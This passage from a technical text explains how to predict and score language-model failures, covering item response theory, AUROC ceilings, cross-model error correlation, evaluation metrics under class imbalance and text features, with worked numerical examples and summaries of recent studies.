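$$P(\text{model } a \text{ solves item } t)=\sigma(\theta_a-\beta_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\beta_t)}} .$$

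A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, are simply $\theta_a-\beta_t$.

Suppose model A solves item 1 on 73% of tries and item 2 on 27%. Model B solves item 1 on 27% of tries, and nobody has run it on item 2. Model A's log-odds are $+1$ on the first item and $-1$ on the second, so item 2 is 2 units harder. Model B's log-odds on item 1 are $-1$, so on item 2 they should be $-3$, which is a success rate of 4.7%. Only differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so the scale needs an anchor. Setting the average ability to zero gives these values:

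| | Item 1 ($\beta=0$) | Item 2 ($\beta=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A ($\theta=1$) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B ($\theta=-1$) | 27% | 4.7% (inferred) |

Real data are patchier. Krsteski and Meyer fitted the formula to results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. Many agent–task pairs were missing, and the rest averaged only 1.2 tries. If an agent passes its only try at a task, its success rate is 100%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Krsteski and Meyer therefore couldn't find the abilities and difficulties with the direct method used in the example. Instead, they estimated them all together, starting from the assumption that each was probably close to zero.

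The fitted numbers separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.937. Krsteski and Meyer scored the formula on the same results they had fitted it to, so this measures how well one number per task can describe the data. Even when every task was given the same difficulty, the AUROC was 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones.

A tester can use item difficulty to predict failures by training a predictor to estimate $\beta$ from the input, measuring the model's $\theta$ on some graded runs, and computing $f(x)=\sigma(\beta(x)-\theta)$. Pooling results from many models gives a much less noisy label than a single graded answer. But the method assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for every model, so it cannot represent a model that is good at law and poor at arithmetic. As Krsteski and Meyer point out, the difficulty estimate also reflects anything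 else that affects the results. A task that is impossible to complete in its test environment looks very hard, and a task that the models have memorised looks easy.

### The highest score the labels allow

Even a perfect predictor can't get a perfect score if the outcomes are partly random. Suppose that half of the inputs fail on 90% of runs and the other half on 10%, and that a predictor knows these chances exactly. The tester runs each input once. Of the failures, 90% come from the hard half, and of the successes, 90% come from the easy half. AUROC compares a random failure with a random success:

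- With probability $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, the failure is a hard input and the success is an easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly.
- With probability $0.18$, both come from the same half. The predictor gives them equal scores, which counts as half right and adds $0.09$.
- With probability $0.01$, the failure is an easy input and the success is a hard one, and the ranking is wrong.

The AUROC is $0.81+0.09=0.90$. No predictor that has only the input can do better on these labels.

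The same reasoning gives the ceiling for any mix of inputs. Take two inputs at random, with failure chances $h$ and $l$, where $h\ge l$. The riskier one fails alone with probability $h(1-l)$, and the safer one fails alone with probability $l(1-h)$. The difference between these is $h-l$, and their sum averages $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall failure rate. The best possible AUROC is therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=\frac12+\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[h-l]}{4p(1-p)} .$$

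In the example, $h-l$ is 0.8 for half of the pairs and 0 for the rest, which gives $0.5+0.4/1=0.90$ again. With failure chances of 70% and 30%, the ceiling drops to 0.70. The ceiling can still be high when failures are rare. If 1% of inputs fail half the time and the others never fail, it is above 0.99. It is low when many similar inputs each have a small chance of failing.

So an AUROC of 0.85 might be mediocre on one test set and close to the maximum on another. A tester can estimate the maximum by running a sample of the inputs repeatedly and estimating how much the chance of failure varies between them. Each input needs a fair number of runs, because with only two or three, equally risky inputs can look different by luck, which makes the estimated maximum too high.

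Majority voting raises the ceiling. In the 90%/10% example, a hard input fails a vote of five tries 99.1% of the time, and the best possible AUROC rises to 0.991. But the predictor then estimates the chance of failing a vote, and a tester who wants the failure rate for single answers still needs single-answer labels. Noise in those labels slows down training without biasing it, since over enough inputs the passes and failures average out to the true chances. (A wrong answer key does bias it, because the same mistake recurs on every try.)

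When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high, its majority-vote accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of their linear predictor fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Most of that fall came from the linear predictor, because a small neural network given the same hidden states and labels reached 0.76 at high effort. The ceiling must therefore have been at least about that high, so the failures that remained after long reasoning were not all random slips.

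### Repeated tries, rewording and format

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outcomes change when the task stays nearly the same. It used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted as passed only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

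All five models could solve every family at least some of the time. A tester who ran each question once would therefore label many inputs as safe even though the model sometimes fails on them, or fails when a detail changes. Weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

These failure rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The consistency score combines the effects of randomness between tries and differences between variants.

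Measuring the effect of wording alone requires rewordings that leave the task unchanged. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, describes one way to get them. A program first checks that each rewording differs from the original and keeps every number and every phrase that must stay exact. A language model then judges whether the rewording still asks for exactly the same information, and for most styles another check tests whether it has the intended style. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 120 rewordings and agreed on whether the meaning was preserved in every case, but on whether the style was right in only 82.5%. The meaning check matters most for labelling, because without it a rewording that changed the question and its answer would be recorded as a failure.

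A question's format can cause failures that have little to do with its content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a tendency to choose certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it may matter much less for large ones. A simple precaution is to count a question as solved only if the model is right in every rotation, which excludes questions it gets right only when the answer falls on a letter it tends to choose.

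Ali also found that a single model's answers showed no detectable pattern across questions when they were drawn independently, but did when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A predictor trained on labels from one such pass could mistake the quirks of that prompt for properties of the inputs. Worked examples can have very large effects, as they did when GPT-3 was used to tidy data. Testers should therefore collect labels with the prompt the deployed system uses, and vary it if the system does.

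### Borrowing failures from other models

The humanoid's predictor learned from earlier versions of the same agent. With language models, a tester can often learn from entirely different models, because public leaderboards record those models' results on each question. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) tests how far such results can replace new runs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared two kinds of predictor. A specific assessor learns from only one model's results, so each new model needs thousands of graded runs. A generic assessor learns from the results of many models and predicts from a description of the prompt, $\phi(x)$, and a description of the model, $g(m)$. For $g(m)$, they used a list of ones and zeros showing which of 100 fixed reference questions the model passed or failed. To predict how a new model will do, a tester runs it on those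 100 questions and gives the list to the assessor.

The prompt was described using an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate language model computes to represent a text's meaning. Some versions of the assessor used the embedding itself, while others used the prompt's similarity to each of the 100 reference questions, which worked better more often. The researchers chose the version and type of classifier that best predicted the results of a few models left out of the assessor's training.

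The researchers ran the comparison on two collections. HELM-Lite is a public benchmark with results from many companies' models, and KindsOfReasoning is a set of reasoning tasks that they assembled and ran on 14 OpenAI models. In both cases, the test models differed as much as possible from the training models.

| | KindsOfReasoning | HELM-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 37,529 from 22 datasets | 4,285 from 6 datasets |
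| Models used for training | 8 | 18 |
| Models used to choose the settings | 2 | 4 |
| Models used for the test | 4 versions of GPT-4 | 8 Claude and Llama models |
| Graded runs per new model, specific assessor | 26,270 | 3,000 |
| Graded runs per new model, generic assessor | 100 | 100 |

When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the specific assessor always had the higher AUROC, but usually by a small margin. On KindsOfReasoning, the generic assessor came close with less than 1/200 as many runs of the new model. It also almost always matched or beat two simpler methods. One trained a predictor on only the new model's 100 results and the other used only the older models' pooled results, so both sources of information were useful.

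The tester's choice of 100 questions seems to matter little. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried six ways of choosing informative questions, including clustering and using item difficulties. A random selection did about as well, and using more than about 100 questions brought little improvement.

The results were much worse out of distribution, when the researchers held out one type of task at a time from the training data, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law. AUROC fell for every method, and no method was consistently best. On four of the seven held-out sets, at least one of the simple methods beat the generic assessor. On some sets even the specific assessor did poorly, although it had learned from thousands of the test model's own results on other tasks. The main exceptions were arithmetic in KindsOfReasoning and a mix of common-sense, medical and general-knowledge questions in HELM-Lite,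 where some real predictive power remained.

Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that language models may be inherently hard to predict, partly because they are random, though they note that better features might help. I think the features are a likelier explanation than randomness. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, and the same models were predictable on familiar datasets.

 

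A question's embedding indicates fairly clearly which dataset it comes from, so a predictor can score well by learning the typical success rate on each dataset, without learning what makes one question harder than another. Those rates don't help on a new dataset. The researchers also chose their settings using questions from the training datasets, and they suggest that validating on other datasets might reduce the overfitting.

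### Whether other models fail on the same inputs

Borrowed labels help only if the other models fail where the model under test fails. Much of the research on shared errors instead measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, compared with 13% by chance.

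On HuggingFace, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated connection. Both are among the 18 models whose results were used to train the HELM-Lite assessor, so it probably learned from fewer than 18 independent sources.

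Agreement of this kind suggests that models share misconceptions, but it doesn't measure how likely one model is to fail a question that another has failed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But all 15 were wrong on the same question only 1.6% of the time, while the best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, so at least one other model solved about 83% of the questions that the best one missed. A few of those successes must be lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

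Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a measure closer to what a failure predictor needs. They ran 38 models five times per question on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for the overlap expected by chance, given each model's error rate and how likely each wrong option was to be chosen. A score of 0 means no more overlap than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

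They also measured how similar two models' writing is by checking how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their answers to open-ended prompts together. The least similar fifth or so of pairs had an average overlap of 0.086, and the most similar pairs had 0.167. Both figures are modest but above chance. Models that wrote more alike shared more failures on all ten benchmarks, though the link was weak, so a tester who can choose which model to borrow failures from should prefer one that writes like the model under test.

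Two other studies report strong correlations between models, but on outcomes further removed from pass or fail. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with people's in psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do well and badly on the same experiments, though this result is for whole experiments, not single inputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. Some of this correlation arises because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. But the paper reports that the correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, so surprise can't explain all of it.

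A much weaker model's failures do little to predict a stronger model's failures, even if exactly the same items are hard for both. Models A and B from the earlier example follow the one-parameter formula perfectly. On an equal mix of the two items, A fails 50% of the time. If B has failed on an item, the chance that A fails on it rises only to 53%, because B fails on nearly everything. If B has succeeded, A's chance of failing drops to 34%. A weak model's successes can therefore help a tester decide which inputs to skip, but the tester needs results from models of similar strength to find the inputs on which a strong model fails.

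Ali's results suggest that a predictor may not learn much more from other models' answers than overall skill and item difficulty. Once Ali had removed the effect of answer letters, only a marginal pattern remained across the 24 models, and most of it came from Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of near-duplicates. With so few models, the test could easily miss a weaker pattern. But the result fits the finding that random reference questions work as well as carefully chosen ones, which is what we would expect if the 100 results mainly measure a model's overall skill.

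### When the model changes

A failure predictor describes one version of a model, and versions don't last long. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that providers such as OpenAI retire old versions as they release new ones, which forces developers to switch. Several of the OpenAI models in their study had been retired by the time the paper appeared.

Individual failures go out of date quickly. Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions in May and June 2026, based on errors that models made then. By November the best models answered 96% to 98% of the benchmark correctly on one try, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress over those six months. A tester who kept only a list of failed prompts would find that models now pass many of them.

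A predictor may stay useful longer than such a list, depending on what the update changes. If the update makes the model better at everything, the item response formula needs only a new $\theta$. Raising model A's ability from 1 to 2 cuts its failure rate from 27% to 12% on item 1 and from 73% to 50% on item 2. The old predictor overestimates both failure rates but still ranks the items correctly, and a modest number of new runs can correct its estimates.

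An update that changes which inputs are hard does more damage, because it makes the predictor's ranking wrong. A similar change can happen without new training. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort, the correlation between the difficulty their predictor assigned to a problem and its difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Labels collected at one reasoning setting may therefore predict failures poorly at another.

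The KindsOfReasoning experiment, which used older OpenAI models' results to predict GPT-4's, comes closest to testing how well a predictor holds up as it ages. One method used no GPT-4 results, as if a tester had kept using an old predictor after the model changed. Adding 100 GPT-4 results usually helped, or at least did no harm, on familiar datasets, but the old predictor was sometimes better on unfamiliar ones.

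A hundred results are informative only if some of them are failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of passing all 100 reference questions, in which case its results look the same as those of a model ten times as reliable. The reference set for such a model would have to consist of questions chosen because similar models fail on them.

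## Scoring a failure predictor

Testers score a failure predictor by comparing its predictions with what the model under test did on inputs that were not in the predictor's training data. They can use several measures for this comparison, and a predictor can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Six measures on ten inputs

Here are ten made-up inputs in order of predicted risk. The model ran once on each, and then 20 more times to show how often it fails.

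| Input | Predicted chance of failure | Single run | Failures in 20 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | fail | 17 |
| B | 0.80 | pass | 8 |
| C | 0.70 | fail | 15 |
| D | 0.60 | pass | 4 |
| E | 0.40 | pass | 6 |
| F | 0.30 | fail | 10 |
| G | 0.25 | pass | 2 |
| H | 0.20 | pass | 3 |
| I | 0.10 | pass | 1 |
| J | 0.05 | pass | 0 |

AUROC is the fraction of failure-pass pairs in which the failure has the higher score. In the single runs, three failures and seven passes make 21 pairs. A scores higher than all seven passes, C higher than six and F higher than four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. Only the order of the scores matters, so a badly calibrated predictor can still have a high AUROC.

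The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-c_i\big)^2 .$$

The ten inputs give a Brier score of 0.187, and lower is better. Predicting the overall failure rate $q$ for every input would score $q(1-q)$, which is 0.21 here, so this predictor is only slightly better than a constant guess. That comparison is essential when failures are rare, because a constant guess then scores close to 0. If a model fails once in 1,000 inputs, for example, the constant guess scores about 0.001. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also use Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that the constant guess gets 0 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

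Calibration error compares predicted chances of failure with observed failure rates, group by group. The four riskiest inputs had an average prediction of 75%, and 50% of them failed. The other six had an average prediction of 22%, and 17% failed. Weighting the two gaps by group size gives an error of 13 percentage points. A low calibration error doesn't make a predictor useful for choosing what to test, because predicting the overall failure rate of 30% for all ten inputs would give an error of zero.

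Rank correlation needs a graded target, such as the failure counts in the last column or an item difficulty. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an input's predicted rank and its actual rank. F is sixth by prediction but third by failures, so it adds 9 to the sum. The whole sum is 20, and $\rho$ is 0.88. *TRACE* (2026), a method for dividing a training budget among tasks, uses this measure because the order of the tasks matters more there than calibration.

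An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate a system would be if it refused the riskiest inputs first. The model is 70% accurate on all ten inputs. Refusing A, B and C leaves seven inputs, one of which the model fails, so accuracy rises to 86%. Pacchiardi and colleagues use this curve to find the largest share of inputs a system can accept while keeping errors within a set tolerance. Here the system can accept seven of the ten inputs at a tolerance of 20%, but only four at 10%. The curve reflects both the predictor and the model, since a more accurate model starts from a higher point.

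The last measure is the share of top-ranked inputs that actually fail. Two of the top three failed, or 67%, compared with an average of 30% for three inputs picked at random.

A tester who used only the Brier score could reject a good predictor. Dividing all ten predictions by ten raises the Brier score to 0.265, worse than the constant guess, but changes neither the order of the tests nor the importance-weighted estimate of the failure rate. Calibration matters much more to someone who has to decide whether a 5% risk is acceptable.

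### When failures are rare

Suppose a model fails on 100 out of 100,000 inputs, and a predictor catches 80% of those failures but wrongly flags 5% of the other inputs. It flags $80+4{,}995=5{,}075$ inputs, and the model fails on only 1.6% of them, so the predictor is poor as a warning. But a tester who runs the flagged inputs finds about one failure per 63 runs, compared with one per 1,000 when testing at random, which is about 16 times as many failures for the same number of runs.

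This predictor has an AUROC of 0.875. If 30,000 of the inputs failed, the AUROC would be the same, but 87% of the flagged inputs would be real failures. So a tester can't estimate from AUROC alone how many runs it will take to find each failure. For finding failures, the better measure is the share of failures among as many top-ranked inputs as the tester can run.

Many papers switch from AUROC to AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, when failures are rare. AUPRC is roughly the average of one precision per failure, which is the share of failures among the inputs ranked at or above it. For the ten inputs, these precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to switch. They prove that swapping two neighbouring inputs that are in the wrong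 order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. In the table, swapping B with C raises AUROC to 0.86 and AUPRC to 0.83. Swapping E with F also raises AUROC to 0.86, but raises AUPRC only to 0.76.

The choice therefore depends on which mistakes matter. A tester who will run only the top of the list has a good reason to prefer AUPRC, but tuning a failure predictor by AUPRC could worsen its ranking of the kinds of input where failures are scarcer. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly picked the best of several random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group.

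Estimating a failure rate has the opposite priority, because the worst mistake is a real failure with a very low score. When tests follow the square-root rule, the variance depends on the average of $\sqrt f$ times the average of $c/\sqrt f$, both taken over ordinary inputs. For rare failures, the guided test therefore needs roughly this fraction of the runs that random testing needs:

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}(\sqrt{f})\times\operatorname{mean}(c/\sqrt{f})}{\operatorname{mean}(c)} .$$

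A single failure with a score near zero can make this fraction very large. If the predictor gives each flagged and unflagged input in the 100,000 its group's true failure rate, the fraction is 0.41. The predictor therefore finds failures 16 times faster but reduces the work needed for the estimate only 2.5-fold. If it caught 95% of the failures instead of 80%, the search would be 19 times faster instead of 16, but the reduction in work for the estimate would double to about 5-fold. Computing this fraction requires held-out failures, and a very reliable model has few.

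### What AUROC measures when many agents are pooled

Krsteski and Meyer raise a different problem with AUROC. They study how to predict a task's difficulty for language-model agents before any agent attempts it, and they criticise the one earlier study they found on this, *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026), for scoring its predictions by AUROC.

Their 5,230 tasks come from 17 benchmarks, which cover coding, web navigation, competition maths, cybersecurity, office work and more. There are 415,470 results in all. Each of the 497 agents combines a language model with a scaffold, the software through which the model acts. The data are a preliminary version of a corpus that Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Messier*. They compiled it mostly from published results, including those Ge and colleagues released.

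The target is the item difficulty $\beta_t$ from item response theory, in which the log-odds of success are $\theta_a-\beta_t$. Write $\hat\beta_t$ for the predicted difficulty. To compute a pooled AUROC, take a successful run by agent $a$ on task $t$ and a failed run by agent $a'$ on task $t'$. The predictor ranks the pair correctly if

$$\theta_a-\hat\beta_t>\theta_{a'}-\hat\beta_{t'},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \theta_a-\theta_{a'}>\hat\beta_t-\hat\beta_{t'} .$$

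If every task has the same difficulty, the right-hand side becomes zero, and the AUROC is the chance that the successful agent is the more able one. If one agent solves 80% of its tasks and another solves 20%, and both attempt the same number, the AUROC is 0.80 even though the predictor uses no information about the tasks.

Krsteski and Meyer tried this on their data, along with two other ways of assigning difficulties.

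| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty | Pairs in correct order within a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own fitted value | 0.937 | 1 | 100% |
| its benchmark's average | 0.806 | 0.519 | 0% |
| the same value for all | 0.715 | undefined | 0% |
| fitted values, shuffled | 0.610 | −0.011 | 50% |

The benchmark average reaches 0.806 because agents solve more tasks on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. It also has a respectable rank correlation, although it cannot rank two tasks from the same benchmark. The constant guesses score zero in the last column, below shuffling, only because the paper counts a tie as an error. To remove the advantage gained from differences between benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer standardised the difficulties within each benchmark to the same average and spread, and trained their predictors on the result.

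How much the mix of agents inflates AUROC depends on the data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied a collection of runs by 17 models. Predicting failure from the model's identity gave an AUROC of only 0.568, while predicting it from the benchmark's own difficulty tiers and topic labels gave 0.826.

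The inflation from agents disappears when a tester has only one model under test, since $\theta$ is then the same in every run. The inflation from benchmarks remains whenever the test set mixes datasets of different difficulty. One remedy, which *LPDS* (2026) applies to maths problems built from templates, is to compute AUROC separately in each group $j$ and then average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_j n_j\,\text{AUROC}_j}{\sum_j n_j},$$

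where $n_j$ is the number of failure–success pairs in the group. A predictor that gives everything in a group the same score gets 0.5. Groups in which the model passed every input drop out of the average, and for a reliable model that could be most of them.

### How well task features predicted difficulty

Krsteski and Meyer compared five sets of features:

- a random number, as a control
- the length of the task's description, on a logarithmic scale
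- an embedding of a reasoning trace, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 thinks through the task in up to 4,000 tokens without attempting it
- the entropy of that trace, as measured by a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base
- everything together, with entropies from five small models, the differences between those models, and facts about the benchmark and the structure of the text

Entropy measures how uncertain the small model is about the next token at each point in the trace. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the entropy is $H=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$, which is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. The researchers summarised these values over the whole trace, then predicted each task's standardised difficulty from the summaries. They used ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with a penalty on large weights.

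They tested the predictor first on held-out tasks from the same 17 benchmarks, then on each benchmark in turn after training it on the other 16. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The random control stayed near zero. In a separate comparison of regression methods using all features, ridge regression ranked the harder of two tasks first 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, where chance is 50%. This accuracy helps somewhat when sorting a large pool of candidate tasks, but very little when judging a single task.

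The same comparison gives somewhat higher rank correlations for ridge regression, 0.454 on familiar benchmarks and 0.277 on unseen ones. The figure for unseen benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.259 across the held-out benchmarks, so a tester with a new benchmark can't count on the average. A random forest did best on familiar benchmarks, at 0.475, and worst on unseen ones, at 0.130, probably because it is flexible enough to learn quirks of particular benchmarks. Similarly, adding more small models to the entropy features brought steady gains on familiar benchmarks but not on unseen ones.

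Even a perfect predictor would score below 1 on this test, because the target difficulties are estimates from incomplete data. These estimates are somewhat related to human effort, with a rank correlation of 0.42 between difficulty and time taken on 1,676 tasks with recorded human times.

Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing the features for 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, a twenty-fifth of the 100 million needed for ten graded runs of each task. That comparison suits a benchmark designer who wants difficulty estimates that hold for many agents. A tester with one model may need only one run per task, which takes 100,000 tokens, 2.5 times the 40,000 needed to compute the task's features. The saving in money is probably larger, because small open models process much of the text. Neither comparison includes collecting the results needed to train the predictor.

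### The case for the earlier paper

Ge and colleagues described each task in four coding benchmarks by an embedding and by a language model's ratings of properties such as how much specialised knowledge the task requires. They used a linear formula to predict each task's difficulty from these features, then combined that prediction with each agent's known ability to estimate the agent's chance of success. They scored these estimates with AUROC because it works with unequal numbers of successes and failures and needs no cut-off between "will pass" and "will fail".

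Their headline result is an AUROC of 0.841 on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. The paper also reports a baseline of 0.718, which uses only each agent's average success rate and so treats every task as equally difficult. The difference between the two scores shows how much the task features add. Without that comparison, the result would be open to Krsteski and Meyer's objection. Ge and colleagues also scored most of their predictions within one benchmark at a time, so differences in benchmark averages could not raise those scores.

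The table compares the score from their combined features with this baseline and with the score from difficulties fitted to the results themselves. The fitted score is roughly the highest that one difficulty number per task can achieve. The last column gives the share of the gap between the baseline and the fitted score that the features closed.

| Test | Baseline | Combined features | Fitted difficulties | Gap closed |
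|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, new tasks | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 | 54% |
| SWE-bench Pro, new tasks | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 | 41% |
| GSO, new tasks | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, new tasks | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 30% |
| SWE-bench Pro, whole benchmark unseen | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 | 30% |
| GSO, whole benchmark unseen | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 | 30% |

Read this way, the results are respectable but much less striking than 0.841 makes them look. On unseen benchmarks, the ratings did better without the embedding, at 0.696 and 0.743. Ge and colleagues call the predictions there a "coarse first estimate". Some of the gain may come from better estimates of the agents' abilities, because the baseline uses raw success rates from other benchmarks, and not every model was tested on the same ones.

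The two papers' results can't be compared directly, because Ge and colleagues predicted success on coding tasks and gave their predictor information that Krsteski and Meyer didn't use, including each task's tests and a reference solution. When the ratings were based only on the problem statement, Ge and colleagues' predictor had an AUROC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified. Benchmark designers usually have the tests and sometimes the solution, but a tester working with ordinary user requests has neither.

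### Choosing an input or stopping a run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in scores for a single agent that attempts each task several times. In one of their examples, an agent solved one coding task on nine of ten tries and another on one of ten. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk and every run of the second a 90% risk has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC within either task is 0.50, because it gives all ten runs the same risk.

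If $w$ is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs are of the same task, the pooled score splits into

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}} .$$

With only two tasks, $w$ is 18%. In the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below 0.07%, so the pooled score almost entirely reflected which tasks are hard.

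A failure predictor, in the sense used here, doesn't need to tell apart two runs of the same input, because a tester uses it to choose what to run. But a high pooled score doesn't by itself show that a monitor can recognise a run that is going wrong. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published predictor that uses a model's internal states after the first few tokens of its reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was only 0.496. In a larger set of runs, a predictor based only on how often the model solved each problem on its other attempts reached 0.873.

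Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and found that using task difficulty to decide what to attempt solved more tasks than stopping unpromising runs early. Early stopping began to help only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

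## Features computed from the text

The predictors for simulated cars and robots received inputs that were already numbers, such as the twelve that describe a race track. A prompt is text, so the tester must first choose how to turn it into numbers. That choice limits what the predictor can learn. If two prompts produce the same numbers, they get the same predicted risk, even if the model under test always passes one and fails the other.

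### From counting words to measuring surprise

Suppose a model has to decide whether "He finally kicked the bucket yesterday" is literal or figurative. The features that take the least compute are counts. This sentence has 6 words, 38 characters and no digits. Zhou and colleagues gave their random forest yes-or-no properties that were about as simple.

Counting word sequences, or n-grams, takes little more computation. The example contains five two-word sequences, from "he finally" to "bucket yesterday". The predictor gets one number for each sequence in its training data, and sequences not found there contribute nothing. If "over" replaces "yesterday", the man is kicking a real bucket, but four of the five sequences stay the same.

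Word vectors let a predictor learn something about words that are rare in its training data. Tools such as Word2Vec give each word a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual way to represent a whole prompt is to average its words' lists. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but the table uses two per word to show the arithmetic. All its values are made up, and its last two columns are for surprisal, explained below.

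| Word | Vector | Probability given the earlier words | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | (1, 0) | 1/16 | 4 |
| finally | (0, 1) | 1/512 | 9 |
| kicked | (4, 1) | 1/128 | 7 |
| the | (0, 0) | 1/4 | 2 |
| bucket | (2, 3) | 1/2 | 1 |
| yesterday | (−1, 1) | 1/128 | 7 |
| Average | (1, 1) | | 5 |

Averaging discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical features.

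A sentence embedding keeps some of that information, because a neural network processes the whole text at once. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns any prompt into 3,072 numbers. But developers train embeddings to place texts with similar meanings close together, and such texts can differ greatly in difficulty, as "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 17,389 × 24,671?" do.

Testers can also fine-tune a small language model to predict failures directly from the text, as *General Scales* did for one of its baselines. The model learns its own features, but it needs more computing power and usually more labels.

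Surprisal measures how unexpected each token is. A language model processes the prompt and gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. The surprisal is

$$s(t_i)=-\log_2 P(t_i\mid t_{<i}),$$

so a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. The example has an average of 5 bits and a maximum of 9. The scoring model can be a small one, like those that supplied Krsteski and Meyer's entropy features for agent tasks, or it can be the model under test. Using the model under test takes more computing power, but it still doesn't have to write an answer.

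### Four representations and 41 models

Pacchiardi and colleagues used PredictaBoard to compare n-grams, two kinds of word vector (Word2Vec and fastText) and OpenAI's embeddings. They combined each with three classifiers: two versions of logistic regression, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees that correct one another's errors. They trained each of the 12 combinations separately for each of 41 language models, which made 492 pairs of model and predictor.

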